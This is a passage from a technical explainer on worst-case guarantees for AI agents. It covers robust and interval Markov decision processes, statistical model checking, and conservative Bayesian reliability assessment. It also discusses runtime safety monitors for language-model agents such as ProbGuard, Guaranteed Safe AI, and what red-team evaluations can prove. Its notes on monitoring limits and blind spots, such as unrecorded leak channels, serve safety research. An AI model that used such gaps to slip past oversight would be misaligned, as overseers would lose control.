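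Iyengar suggests choosing between the versions by time scale. A driver returns to the same junction long after the traffic has changed, while data packets return to a network node so quickly that conditions may be the same. On that reasoning, a model's weights are an unknown that stays fixed during a single task, but the mix of requests from its users can change over a year.

### Does nature see the agent's action?

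When a link connects actions in the same state, the worst case also depends on whether the probabilities are chosen before or after the agent's action is known. Suilen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions and an unknown x between 0.1 and 0.9. One action leads to the worse outcome with probability x, and the other with probability 1 − x.

Their numbers fit the duplicate-file agent if x is the share of originals, a right decision earns 100 points and a wrong one earns 50. If nature chooses x after the agent picks an action, it can make that action wrong 90% of the time, so the agent can expect only 55 points. If nature must choose x before the agent acts, the agent can toss a fair coin between deleting and keeping. It will be right half the time whatever x is, so it can expect 75 points. An agent that always deletes or always keeps can count on only 55 in either case, because nature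 can choose the worst x for that policy.

Robust value iteration, as described earlier, lets nature move second, so it gives 55. That figure is too pessimistic if the files were on the disk before the agent started, but it is right if an attacker can predict the coin toss and plant a file accordingly, for instance because the agent's random numbers are easy to guess.

### What the links cost

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) worked out how hard these problems are for discounted rewards when nature chooses once. For convex sets, their results are:

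| Links allowed | Finding a given policy's worst case | Policy the agent may need |
|---|---|---|
| None (state-action rectangular) | Polynomial time | Same action on every visit |
| Between actions in one state (state rectangular) | Polynomial time | Same random mix of actions on every visit |
| Between states (non-rectangular) | NP-hard | Random and dependent on history |

"Polynomial time" means computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. Without convexity, finding the worst case is NP-hard in general, even for the two rectangular kinds.

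Computing the worst case is hard even when the agent has no choices to make, as a proof by Grand-Clément shows. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a traveler can visit every town on a map exactly once and return home. Each town becomes a state, and the process can move only along roads. The probabilities of leaving a town must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of entering it from all the towns. This second rule links the states. The worst case is the choice of probabilities that best keeps the process away from home. The average time to return can't exceed the number of towns, and every return can take exactly that long only if a complete round trip exists. Anyone who could always compute the worst case quickly could therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

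The history in the last row of the table matters because past outcomes give evidence about the hidden cause. An agent that has seen its first check miss several harmful actions has reason to think θ is high. With a rectangular set, learning from past outcomes can't improve the worst-case guarantee, although it can still help when the true model is not the worst one.

Non-rectangular sets also make the best policy depend on where the process starts. Grand-Clément gives an example where the best action in a state depends on whether the process is certain to start there or might start elsewhere. Value iteration cannot represent this because it assigns each state a single value and a single best action. He also shows that, in a precise sense, rectangularity is the weakest assumption about the set that keeps such methods valid in general.

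### Linked sets that remain tractable

These results do not apply to some kinds of link. One kind limits the total error across all states, on the reasoning that an analyst's estimates are unlikely to all be as wrong as possible at once. Suppose the best estimate is that two checks each miss 25% of harmful actions, and the errors in the two estimates add up to at most 0.15. The worst case splits the error equally, so the chance that both checks miss a harmful action is 0.325 × 0.325, or about 0.106. If each estimate could be off by the full 0.15, the worst-case chance would again be 0.16.

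Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study sets with this kind of total limit in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Each set is a union of infinitely many rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the permitted error among states and actions. They use this structure to build what they describe as the first algorithms for finding a policy's worst case over non-rectangular sets. In their experiments, the algorithms did much better than brute-force search.

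Probabilities can also be linked because states share ingredients. Suppose every situation an agent meets is a known blend of a few basic types, such as coding, email and web browsing, and only the distribution of what happens next in each type is unknown. These distributions affect many states at once, so the set of possible probabilities is not rectangular. But Grand-Clément shows that ordinary robust value iteration still gives the exact worst case if the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action. The next states then have the same ranking from worst to best wherever the process is, so a distribution that is worst for one state is worst for all of them, and the extra freedom that the rectangular extension gives nature doesn't make the worst case any worse. This argument fails for the two checks, because a high θ hurts at the first check and a low θ hurts at the second.

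The condition on rewards is essential. If the reward can also depend on the next state, finding the worst case is NP-hard even when all states share a single unknown distribution. (ChatGPT found the proof of this result.)

### A list of candidate environments

Instead of giving each unknown probability a range, an analyst can list a finite number of complete models. A multi-environment MDP is a set of MDPs that have the same states and actions and differ only in their transition probabilities. One of these MDPs is the true one, and it stays the same throughout. For example, an agent might face one of three versions of a payment system, or a user who is either careless or malicious. This approach preserves the links between probabilities because each MDP specifies all of them together.

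An auditor can check a finished policy that uses limited memory by running the ordinary calculation once for each listed environment and reporting the highest failure probability. The guarantee covers only the listed environments. For example, four environments with θ at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give a worst case of 0.06 for the two checks, slightly below the true worst case of 0.0625.

Finding the best policy is much harder, and for discounted rewards it is NP-hard even with only two environments. Again, the agent may need to learn as it goes. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent chooses repeatedly between two actions. In one environment the first action always works and the second never does, and in the other the reverse is true. Without memory, the agent can do no better than choose by coin toss every time, which succeeds half the time. With memory, it tosses a coin once, sees whether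 the action worked, and succeeds from then on. But the first choice still has a 50% chance of failing, so memory doesn't help if the first failure is a catastrophe.

Computer scientists have studied in more depth the simpler question of whether one policy can reach a goal with probability 1 in every environment. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) shows how to answer it in polynomial time for two environments. A successful policy can alternate between two strategies, one suited to each environment, switching after a fixed number of steps. When the list of environments can be any length, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a modest amount of memory but possibly a very long running time. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) gives an algorithm for this case. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure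 Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) extends the analysis to more complex goals and shows that deciding whether a policy can avoid failure with probability 1 in every environment is at least as hard.

An analyst can also treat the problem as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent doesn't see the full state. Here, the hidden part is which environment the agent is in. The analyst can then use existing POMDP software, but the 2023 algorithm outperformed such methods on a broad set of test problems. In practice, agents often can't see other relevant facts either, such as whether a colleague has already edited a file. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) covers tasks with a limited number of steps in which the agent could be in any of a list of environments and sees only part of the state.

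## Where do the ranges come from, and when do they hold?

The developers in the earlier example could defend a range for each transition probability. For software, such ranges usually come from testing. Testers run the system many times, count what happens next in each state, and turn the counts into intervals. Computer scientists call this statistical model checking. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) survey the statistics behind it and conclude that the standard programs use a needlessly weak method. When failures are rare, the choice of method can determine whether testers can support any claim at all.

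### From counts to a guarantee

Suppose testers observe a new version of the same agent, which has three transitions from Work and two from Warning. They record 10,000 steps from each state. From Work, the agent finishes 9,600 times and runs into a warning 400 times. From Warning, it recovers every time, so the testers never see it fail. The developers will accept a 5% chance that their procedure gives a wrong bound.

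1. They divide the allowed error among the five transitions, so each gets 1%. The chance that at least one interval misses its true value is then at most 5 × 1% = 5%, even if the misses tend to happen together. (Statisticians call this the union bound.)
2. They compute an interval for each transition from its count.
3. They solve the resulting interval MDP for the worst case.

For the second step, the standard programs use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. If n is the number of samples and δ the allowed error, the true probability lies within

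√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the observed frequency. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this half-width is 0.0163. It is the same for a transition that happened 9,600 times and for one that never happened.

The Clopper-Pearson method, often called "exact", calculates its range from the binomial distribution of the count itself. The range includes every probability under which a count as extreme as the observed one would not be too unlikely. If testers never saw a transition in 10,000 steps, the one-sided 99% upper limit on its probability is about 0.00046, because a more likely transition would have appeared at least once more than 99% of the time.

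| Transition | Times seen | Limit from Hoeffding | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work to Fail | 0 | at most 0.0163 | at most 0.00046 |
| Work to Warning | 400 | at most 0.0563 | at most 0.0448 |
| Work to Done | 9,600 | at least 0.9437 | at least 0.9552 |
| Warning to Fail | 0 | at most 0.0163 | at most 0.00046 |
| Warning to Work | 10,000 | at least 0.9837 | at least 0.9995 |

For the same test data, the worst-case chance that the agent ever fails is 1.76% with Hoeffding's limits and 0.050%, or 1 in 2,000, with the exact limits. Both meet the 2% requirement from the earlier example, but only the exact limits could support a claim that the chance is at most 1 in 1,000.

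Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, so it has to allow for as much random variation as a fair coin shows. An event that almost never happens varies far less. To reach a half-width of 0.00046, Hoeffding's inequality would need about 12.5 million samples per state instead of 10,000. (The exact figure of 0.00046 spends the whole 1% on the upper side. That is legitimate if the developers decide beforehand that they need only one limit for each transition. An interval with two ends would give 0.00053.)

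The final claim is that, with 95% confidence, the agent fails in at most 0.05% of tasks. Raising the confidence to 99.9% raises this bound to just 0.093%, because the allowed error enters the formulas only through a logarithm. For the same reason, the limits rise slowly when the error is divided among more transitions. With a million transitions instead of five, the upper limit on the probability of an unseen transition rises from 0.00046 to about 0.0017.

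Sampling takes so much effort mainly because each state needs its own samples. If testers can start tasks only from the beginning, and 4% of steps from Work lead to Warning, they need about 250,000 steps from Work to see 10,000 from Warning. *What Are the Odds?* therefore identifies estimates that an analyst can skip. A state with two possible successors needs only one estimate, since the two probabilities add up to 1. Some transitions inside loops need none, because their exact probabilities don't affect the answer. Skipping these estimates and using better intervals reduced the number of samples by up to a factor of 100 in the tests.

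### Why bother with a model?

Someone who only wants to check one finished agent could count failed tasks instead. If none of 10,000 whole tasks fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. That is lower than the 0.05% above, and it needs no assumption about states.

A model helps when developers still have to choose between policies, because they can use the same counts to evaluate many of them. It also helps when harm requires several unlikely steps in a row. Suppose an agent drafts payments and then reviews its drafts. Testers watch it write 10,000 drafts without an error, then plant errors in 10,000 other drafts, and it catches them all. If we allow a 2.5% chance of error for each stage, the probability of writing an error and the probability of missing one are each at most 0.00037. Their product, about 1 in 7 million, bounds the chance that a wrong payment goes out. Establishing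 the same bound by testing whole tasks would take about 22 million of them. This reduction in testing assumes that a planted error is as easy to catch as one of the agent's own, which nobody has tested.

### Stopping when the interval looks good

Testers usually collect some data, compute a bound, and collect more if the bound is too loose. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, show that this breaks the guarantee if each round uses the full error allowance again. If an interval has a 5% chance of being wrong after 100 samples and a 5% chance after 200, the chance that it is wrong at least once can exceed 5%. With the usual kinds of interval, a tester who kept sampling and recomputing forever would be certain to get a wrong one eventually. Kueffner and colleagues find that most earlier work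 on the subject reuses the allowance in this way, which they say invalidates the proofs.

One fix is to decide in advance how many times to check the results and divide the allowed error probability among those checks. With two planned checks of the agent above, the upper limit on the probability of an unseen transition rises only slightly, from 0.00046 to 0.00053. A better fix is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated confidence, however long sampling continues, so testers can stop whenever they like. Across 320 combinations of model and method, the new tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art.

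### Learning intervals from data

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of learning an interval MDP as data come in. One uses Hoeffding's inequality. The formula printed in the paper divides the half-width by the number of transitions when it should divide the allowed error, which would make the intervals narrower for larger models. The paper's own method, linearly updating intervals, starts with a wide interval for each transition and treats it as if it were based on a few imaginary samples, between 5 and 10 in the experiments. Real counts gradually outweigh the imaginary ones. If the data contradict the current interval, the method gives the old interval less weight and can widen it again.

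The test problems included a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance task, a slippery grid and two betting games, with 100 repetitions of each experiment. The new method found the best policy before the other methods did in every environment. Policies based on single best estimates often did worse in reality than in the learned model, while those from the interval methods generally did at least as well in reality, with some exceptions.

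These intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true probabilities, as *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) points out. For the agent above, the method puts the probability of a warning between 0.0400 and 0.0410 when given all 10,000 steps from Work in one batch. With that many steps, an observed frequency of 0.04 typically varies by about 0.002 either way by chance, so such an interval would contain the true value only about a fifth of the time. The interval may still lead to a good policy, but a safety claim should not rely on it.

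In the drone study by Badings and colleagues, the drone's mass is somewhere between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. The method divides the drone's possible positions and speeds into 480 regions, which become the states. For each of 20,000 samples of random disturbance, it computes a box containing every place the drone could end up for any mass in that range. The number of boxes that lie wholly inside a region gives a lower bound on the probability of landing there, and the number that touch the region gives an upper bound. A wider range of masses makes the boxes larger, which widens the interval between the two bounds.

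The drone had to reach a target position within 12 steps without going too fast. A comparison controller assumed a mass of exactly 1 kg. In simulations at the extreme masses, it succeeded less often than its calculated guarantee from 6% of the starting points. The controllers that allowed for the whole range of masses never fell below their guarantees in simulation, even at masses somewhat outside that range. The experiment kept the random disturbance close to zero to isolate the effect of the unknown mass, so it provides little evidence about how the two combine.

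### Verifying a neural network through intervals

Ranges can also come from grouping states together, without any sampling. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bacci and Parker check policies in which a neural network picks actions at random, with probabilities that depend on a continuous state such as position and speed. They divide the states into regions and use an optimization program to bound the probability of each action within each region. These bounds become the intervals of an interval MDP. If a range is too wide to be useful, they split the region and compute new bounds. The result holds without a confidence level, provided the equations for how the environment responds are correct.

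Without such equations, an analyst has to learn from data how coarse the regions may be. *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) does this by estimating the system's Lipschitz constant, which here measures how quickly the probabilities of what happens next can change between neighboring states. If they change slowly, the regions can be large. The error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)), where n is the number of data points and d is the number of dimensions of the state. Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as much data in two dimensions and 8,192 times as much in ten. The rate is also only asymptotic, which means it describes the error as the data grow without limit and gives no guarantee for any particular data set.

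### Language-model agents

The internal state of a language model has far too many dimensions for this, so researchers have started from the agent's visible behavior. Wang, Wei and colleagues built the ProbGuard monitor from recorded runs, and it intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. With household agents, prompting the agent again at that point cut unsafe behavior by 65% and preserved 80% of the tasks that the unmonitored agent completed. Halting the agent cut unsafe behavior by 94%, but fewer tasks were completed. In driving tests, the monitor gave warnings as early as 15.8 seconds before a violation, at a setting that raised no false alarms.

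These results show that the estimated probabilities can be used to tell riskier moments from safer ones. They do not show that events predicted at 1% happen about 1% of the time, which a safety guarantee depends on.

Dantas and colleagues mention one similar system from outside their review, AgentGuard, which learns an MDP while the agent runs and applies probabilistic model checking to that MDP. They found no study that checks a language-model agent's plans with a tool such as PRISM, though they consider such checking feasible.

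The statistics are harder to carry over than the software. Hoeffding's inequality, the exact method and the confidence sequences all assume that the samples from a state are independent draws from one fixed distribution. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues against this assumption because every step of a language-model agent depends on the context before it. Ten thousand steps from 200 long conversations may therefore contain much less information than 10,000 steps from separate conversations. Testers can avoid this problem by sampling one step per conversation or by counting whole tasks that each start afresh, but both methods need many more runs.

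### Is the truth in the set?

A worst-case bound is guaranteed only for models in the set. The confidence level accounts for the chance that an unlucky sample left the true model outside the set, but not for any other reason it might be outside.

**Conditions can change.** Suilen and colleagues swapped the transition probabilities of one environment partway through learning. They left Hoeffding intervals out of that experiment because the guarantee is meaningless once the distribution changes. Their method was the only one that found the best policy both before and after the swap, provided they capped the weight of old data. The method recovers only after the change shows up in the data, which is too late if the first sign is a serious failure.

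An analyst can widen the intervals in advance to allow for changes in conditions. Suppose the developers assume that new conditions raise the chance of any failure transition by at most 0.001. The limit of 0.00046 becomes 0.00146, and more than two thirds of it now comes from an assumption that the developers can't check with the old tests. For language models, conditions may change simply because users write differently from testers.

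**One state can cover different situations.** In the payment example, the state "reviewing a wrong draft" includes both the errors that testers planted and the errors that the agent makes itself. Suppose one invoice in 100,000 is so misleading that the agent writes a wrong draft and then approves it. Wrong payments then go out at a rate of at least 1 in 100,000, more than 70 times the bound of 1 in 7 million. The 10,000 test drafts had a 90% chance of including no such invoice, and the planted errors could not reveal the problem. The model fails because it treats the two kinds of error as the same state, not because any interval is too narrow.

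Splitting the state would fix this if analysts found the right split. They can look for states that need splitting by checking whether the transition frequencies from a state depend on how the agent got there. But each yes-or-no fact added to the description can double the number of states, so 20 facts can produce about a million states, each of which needs samples.

**A failure can be missing from the model.** Under the definition of an interval MDP in the survey by Suilen and colleagues, a transition with an upper bound of zero has probability zero in every model in the set, however wide the other intervals are. If the file-store agent can email private files to a stranger but its model has no transition for that, the calculated worst case leaves out that failure.

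Most learning methods assume that someone already knows which transitions are possible. Kueffner and colleagues explain that without this knowledge, no finite number of samples can rule out a transition of arbitrarily small probability, and that even such an unlikely transition can decide the outcome of a process that may run forever. Methods usually avoid this problem by assuming that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 1 in 10,000, about 46,000 samples from a state will reveal any given transition with 99% probability, and if it is 1 in a million, about 4.6 million samples are needed. Such a minimum seems hard to justify for an agent that can write arbitrary text.

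Wang, Wei and colleagues handle unseen transitions by adding a small constant to the count of every transition that the domain rules allow. This keeps a possible event from getting probability zero just because nobody observed it. The method doesn't account for events that the states don't describe.

Adding a catch-all state called "anything else" and counting it as a failure works somewhat better. If testers recognize everything that happens in 10,000 steps, the chance of an unrecognized event is at most about 0.0005 per step, so an agent limited to 20 steps per task has at most a 1% chance of meeting one during a task. This bound is loose, and it covers only surprises that can occur under test conditions and would appear in the logs. It doesn't cover an agent that leaks files through a channel nobody records.

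### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, is the most ambitious plan for building on guarantees of this kind. They propose that advanced AI systems should have quantitative safety guarantees built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The working agent's interval MDP, its Fail state and the program that runs robust value iteration together form a very small example of this arrangement.

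The words "relative to the world model" matter most. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that any model will differ from reality, and they want the model to represent uncertainty about itself, either as a probability distribution over rival models or, where nothing justifies a distribution, as a set of them. They also want monitoring during use, so that the system can fall back to a safer mode when observations contradict the model. This monitoring would detect that a drone is heavier than 1.25 kg, but it would not detect a misleading invoice before the first wrong payment.

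Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that they apply to the physical world only as far as the model and the data about starting conditions are accurate. Engineers have equations they trust for a bridge or an aircraft, but nobody has comparable equations for what a released molecule does in a human body, or for how people respond to a persuasive message.

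Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered such objections in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that the guarantees were never meant to be absolute and that a model can be useful without being complete. The model can use deliberately pessimistic assumptions about what it leaves out, and the AI can work in a limited domain where such a model is feasible. AI systems could also help write the models and proofs, which people would audit.

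This reply works well for systems like the drone, where a modest range of masses covers the uncertainty and the controller can still do its job. For a general-purpose agent with an email account, a model pessimistic enough to cover everything people might do in response would probably rule out most useful actions. How much valuable work lies between these two cases is an open empirical question that better proof tools alone won't settle.

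Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work along these lines since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI program. For language-model agents, the 2026 literature is still mostly about what a guarantee would require. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes dividing the problem into layers, each with a contract that guarantees a certain behavior with some probability as long as its assumptions hold. If the developer replaces the underlying language model, the contracts can stay, but someone has to estimate all the probabilities again from new runs. The combined bound also gets looser with every layer, and its reliability depends on whether the errors in the layers' estimates are related. Using a different language model in each layer helps only partly, because leading models share much of their training data and every layer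 works on the same plan.

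## What can tests without a failure show?

The ranges in the last section came from failure counts, which are usually zero for the worst failures. Developers who see a serious failure in testing tend to fix its cause and test again, so safety decisions are often based on a long run of passed tests.

Suppose each test fails with probability p, whatever happened in the other tests. Then n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

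(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 passes, the limit is the 0.03% given in the last section. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to public collections of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from a language model. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 such prompts, the 95% limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. For the largest collection in the review, with 2,100 prompts, the limit is 1 in 701. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving none on the 520 prompts, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

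### Failure rates too low to test

Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many passes. This is feasible for moderate targets. One of the protection systems at the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in Britain had a target of at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act). Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 passes.

The target for the most critical aircraft systems is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show that a system meets this target, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three. That is about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one system, or 340 years for a thousand copies. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours, even if nobody changed the software afterwards.

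Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* (1993), as did Littlewood and Strigini in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems* (1993). Their conclusion is about testing alone. Engineers also know how they designed a system, which parts they have verified, and how similar systems have performed. They can use Bayes' theorem to combine that knowledge with the test results, but they need a prior distribution for the failure probability.

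### Same tests, different priors

Analysts often choose a prior from the beta family, written Beta(a, b), because it makes the calculation easy. After n passes, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + n), and the mean of the failure probability becomes a/(a + b + n). Here are the results of 10,000 passes for three such priors:

| Prior | Mean before testing | Mean after 10,000 passes | Chance that the next 10,000 uses all succeed |
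|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 50% |
| Jeffreys', Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 71% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 99.3% |

The uniform prior treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. Jeffreys' prior is a standard default that puts more weight near 0 and 1. Beta(0.01, 1) is very favorable to the system, since it gives an 87% chance, before any test, that the failure probability is below one in a million.

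The three posterior means differ by a factor of 100, although the tests were the same. If 100 of the 10,000 tests had failed, the means would have been within about 1% of each other. With no failures, the results are compatible with every failure probability from 0 up to about 0.0003, and the prior largely determines how the posterior probability is spread over that range.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against choosing a prior distribution for mathematical convenience. An assessor may be able to justify one or two statements about the failure probability, but a complete distribution implies infinitely many others. When testing produces few or no failures, the result can depend on these unjustified assumptions.

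### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can justify. Every prior consistent with those statements is updated by Bayes' theorem, and the least favorable result is reported. Bishop and colleagues introduced the method in *Toward a formalism for conservative claims about the dependability of software-based systems* (2011). *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a general version of the problem, in which the assessor assigns probabilities to a few intervals and wants to know the chance that the next m uses all succeed.

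Suppose a system will be used 10,000 times, and an assessor can justify only one statement about it: "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.00001." Every prior consistent with this statement puts 90% of its weight somewhere between 0 and 0.00001 and the other 10% somewhere above.

In the worst case before any testing, the 90% is at the top of its interval, a failure probability of 0.00001, and the 10% is at 1, where the system always fails. The chance of 10,000 successes is then 0.9 × 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.9 × 0.905 ≈ 0.814.

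Now 10,000 tests pass. A system that always fails could not have passed them, so the worst place for the 10% has to move. If it sits at some value q, the chance that the next 10,000 uses succeed is

(0.9 × 0.99999^20,000 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^20,000) / (0.9 × 0.99999^10,000 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^10,000)

The bottom line is the probability of passing the tests, and the top line is the probability of passing them and then succeeding 10,000 more times. The worst q is the one that makes this ratio smallest:

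| Value of q | Chance that such a system passes the 10,000 tests | Resulting chance of 10,000 further successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 82% | 0.897 |
| 0.000082 | 44% | 0.881 |
| 0.0003 | 5% | 0.900 |
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 0.905 |

A system with a failure probability of 0.001 would be dangerous, but it would almost never have passed the tests, so putting the doubt there barely lowers the chance of success. A system at 0.00002 would probably have passed, but it would probably also get through the next 10,000 uses without failing. The chance of success is lowest when the doubt is put at 0.000082, where a system has a 44% chance of passing the tests and a 56% chance of failing at least once in the next 10,000 uses. That lowest value, 0.881, is the guaranteed chance of success.

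The tests have raised the guarantee from 0.814 to 0.881, so most of it comes from the assessor's opening statement. Without any such statement, the guaranteed chance would be 0 however many tests had passed, because the set would then include priors with all their weight on very unreliable systems. The most favorable prior in the assessor's set gives a chance of 1, so the test results and the statement together leave a range from 0.881 to 1. (A beta prior that fits the statement, Beta(0.0092, 1), gives 0.994.)

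More passes help less and less. After 100,000 the guarantee is 0.901, and it can never exceed 0.905, the chance of 10,000 successes for a system that fails with probability exactly 0.00001. After 10 million passes, the rule of three would put the 95% limit on the failure probability at 0.0000003, and a system at 0.00001 would have had practically no chance of such a record. Yet the guarantee remains just under 0.905, because some priors in the set give no weight to values below 0.00001, and updating can't add any. To get a higher guarantee, the assessor has to justify some belief in lower values before testing, such as a small probability that the software has no faults at all.

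If one of 10,000 tests fails and the assessor has made only the one statement, the guarantee drops to 0, and no number of later successes will raise it. This is because the statement allows a prior that puts 90% of its probability on a failure probability of exactly 0. The failure rules out that 90%, and the remaining 10% can be arbitrarily close to certain failure. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative, arguing that it shows how little the assessor's statement excludes. An assessor who can also justify believing that the failure probability is low but not zero gets a useful answer.

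Even when an assessor has hardly any prior belief in the system, the conservative method can require far more tests than a convenient prior. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 passes are enough to support a 99% chance that the next 46 uses succeed. When Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals, and allowed any distribution within each, the same claim required about 39,000 to 47,000 passes, depending on the interval boundaries. With one failure, the uniform prior required 9,229 tests and the conservative method about 52,000 to 63,000.

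The worst prior also depends on the question. If the assessor wants to know how confident they can be that the failure probability is at most 0.0001, the worst prior puts its 10% just above 0.0001, and the guaranteed confidence after 10,000 passes is 95.7%. Someone who reused the earlier prior, with its 10% at 0.000082, would report 100%, because all of that prior's weight lies below the limit. Zhao and colleagues describe this as an easy mistake to make, and it always makes the result too optimistic.

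### Road tests of autonomous vehicles

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, human drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, had calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. This figure again follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

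If developers aim for a car 100 times safer than a human driver and are 90% confident before road testing that they have succeeded, the conservative method requires only 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence. A 90% belief is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence is odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. The worst-case prior assigns the remaining 10% probability to the human death rate, and a car at that rate has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death. The much safer car has a 99% chance, which is 2.1 times as high. If the developers start with only 10% confidence, the odds have to rise 171-fold, and the requirement becomes 476 million miles.

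So prior knowledge can save about 200 million miles of driving, but only because the assessor was already 90% sure of something much stronger than the final claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by established methods because they contain no machine learning. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, calls justifying beliefs as strong as cars require an unsolved problem. The demands are easier to meet for a vehicle in a restricted setting, such as a farm. If the assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle meets a goal of 1 failure in 10,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles would support a claim of 1 in 1,000.

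Deaths during testing make the conservative figures much larger:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths during testing | Miles needed, uniform prior | Miles needed, conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles | 43 | 6.4 billion | 78.9 billion |
| At most 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles | 1 | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |

The conservative figures assume the same 90% belief as before, plus certainty that no car can do better than one death in 10^15 miles. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly that limit, where even one death is nearly impossible. A death therefore shifts almost all the probability to the remaining 10%, and only a very long record without further deaths shifts it back. This makes the result sensitive to a limit that few people would think important. If the assessor could justify a limit of one death in 10^12 miles instead, the requirement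 after one death would fall from 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion.

Suppose version A of a car has driven the 69 million miles and its developers then release version B. If the assessor is certain that B is at least as safe as A, B needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99% confident, B has to drive about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% confidence, about 170 million. That is more than A needed, because the assessor has no direct belief about how safe B is, only about how it compares with A. The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city.

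Zhao and colleagues also advise against inferring safety from a falling rate of disengagements, which occur when a human driver takes over. The rate depends on how alert the drivers are and how much they trust the car. More fundamentally, a trend describes past updates, and the latest update may have made the car worse without anyone knowing until the next failure.

### Rare catastrophes inside a Markov model

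Conservative estimates can also supply probabilities for transitions that testers never observe. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, modeled an underwater robot that searches for a valve panel and turns a valve. In their six-state Markov chain, the robot can drift into muddy water while searching, then either return to the search or fail, in rare cases catastrophically.

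For the catastrophic transition, the assessor is 90% confident that the probability is zero. The researchers simulated 49 missions with the true probability set at 0.00001, and no catastrophe occurred. The least favorable prior then gives an expected value of 0.000032. The other transitions happen often enough to be counted, so the researchers used ranges of priors for them and obtained ranges of estimates. With all of these estimates in the model, the probability of a catastrophe in the next mission was between about 0.0008 and 0.00155, and the probability of completing the mission was between 0.857 and 0.961.

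These ranges provide weaker assurance than the worst cases in an interval MDP. The 0.000032 is the highest *expected* value that any prior in the set allows, not a limit that the true probability is unlikely to exceed. It was about three times the true value here, but it could be below the true value in another case. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues later extended the approach in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) so that the rates of catastrophic events also enter the model as ranges.

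### When test results are linked

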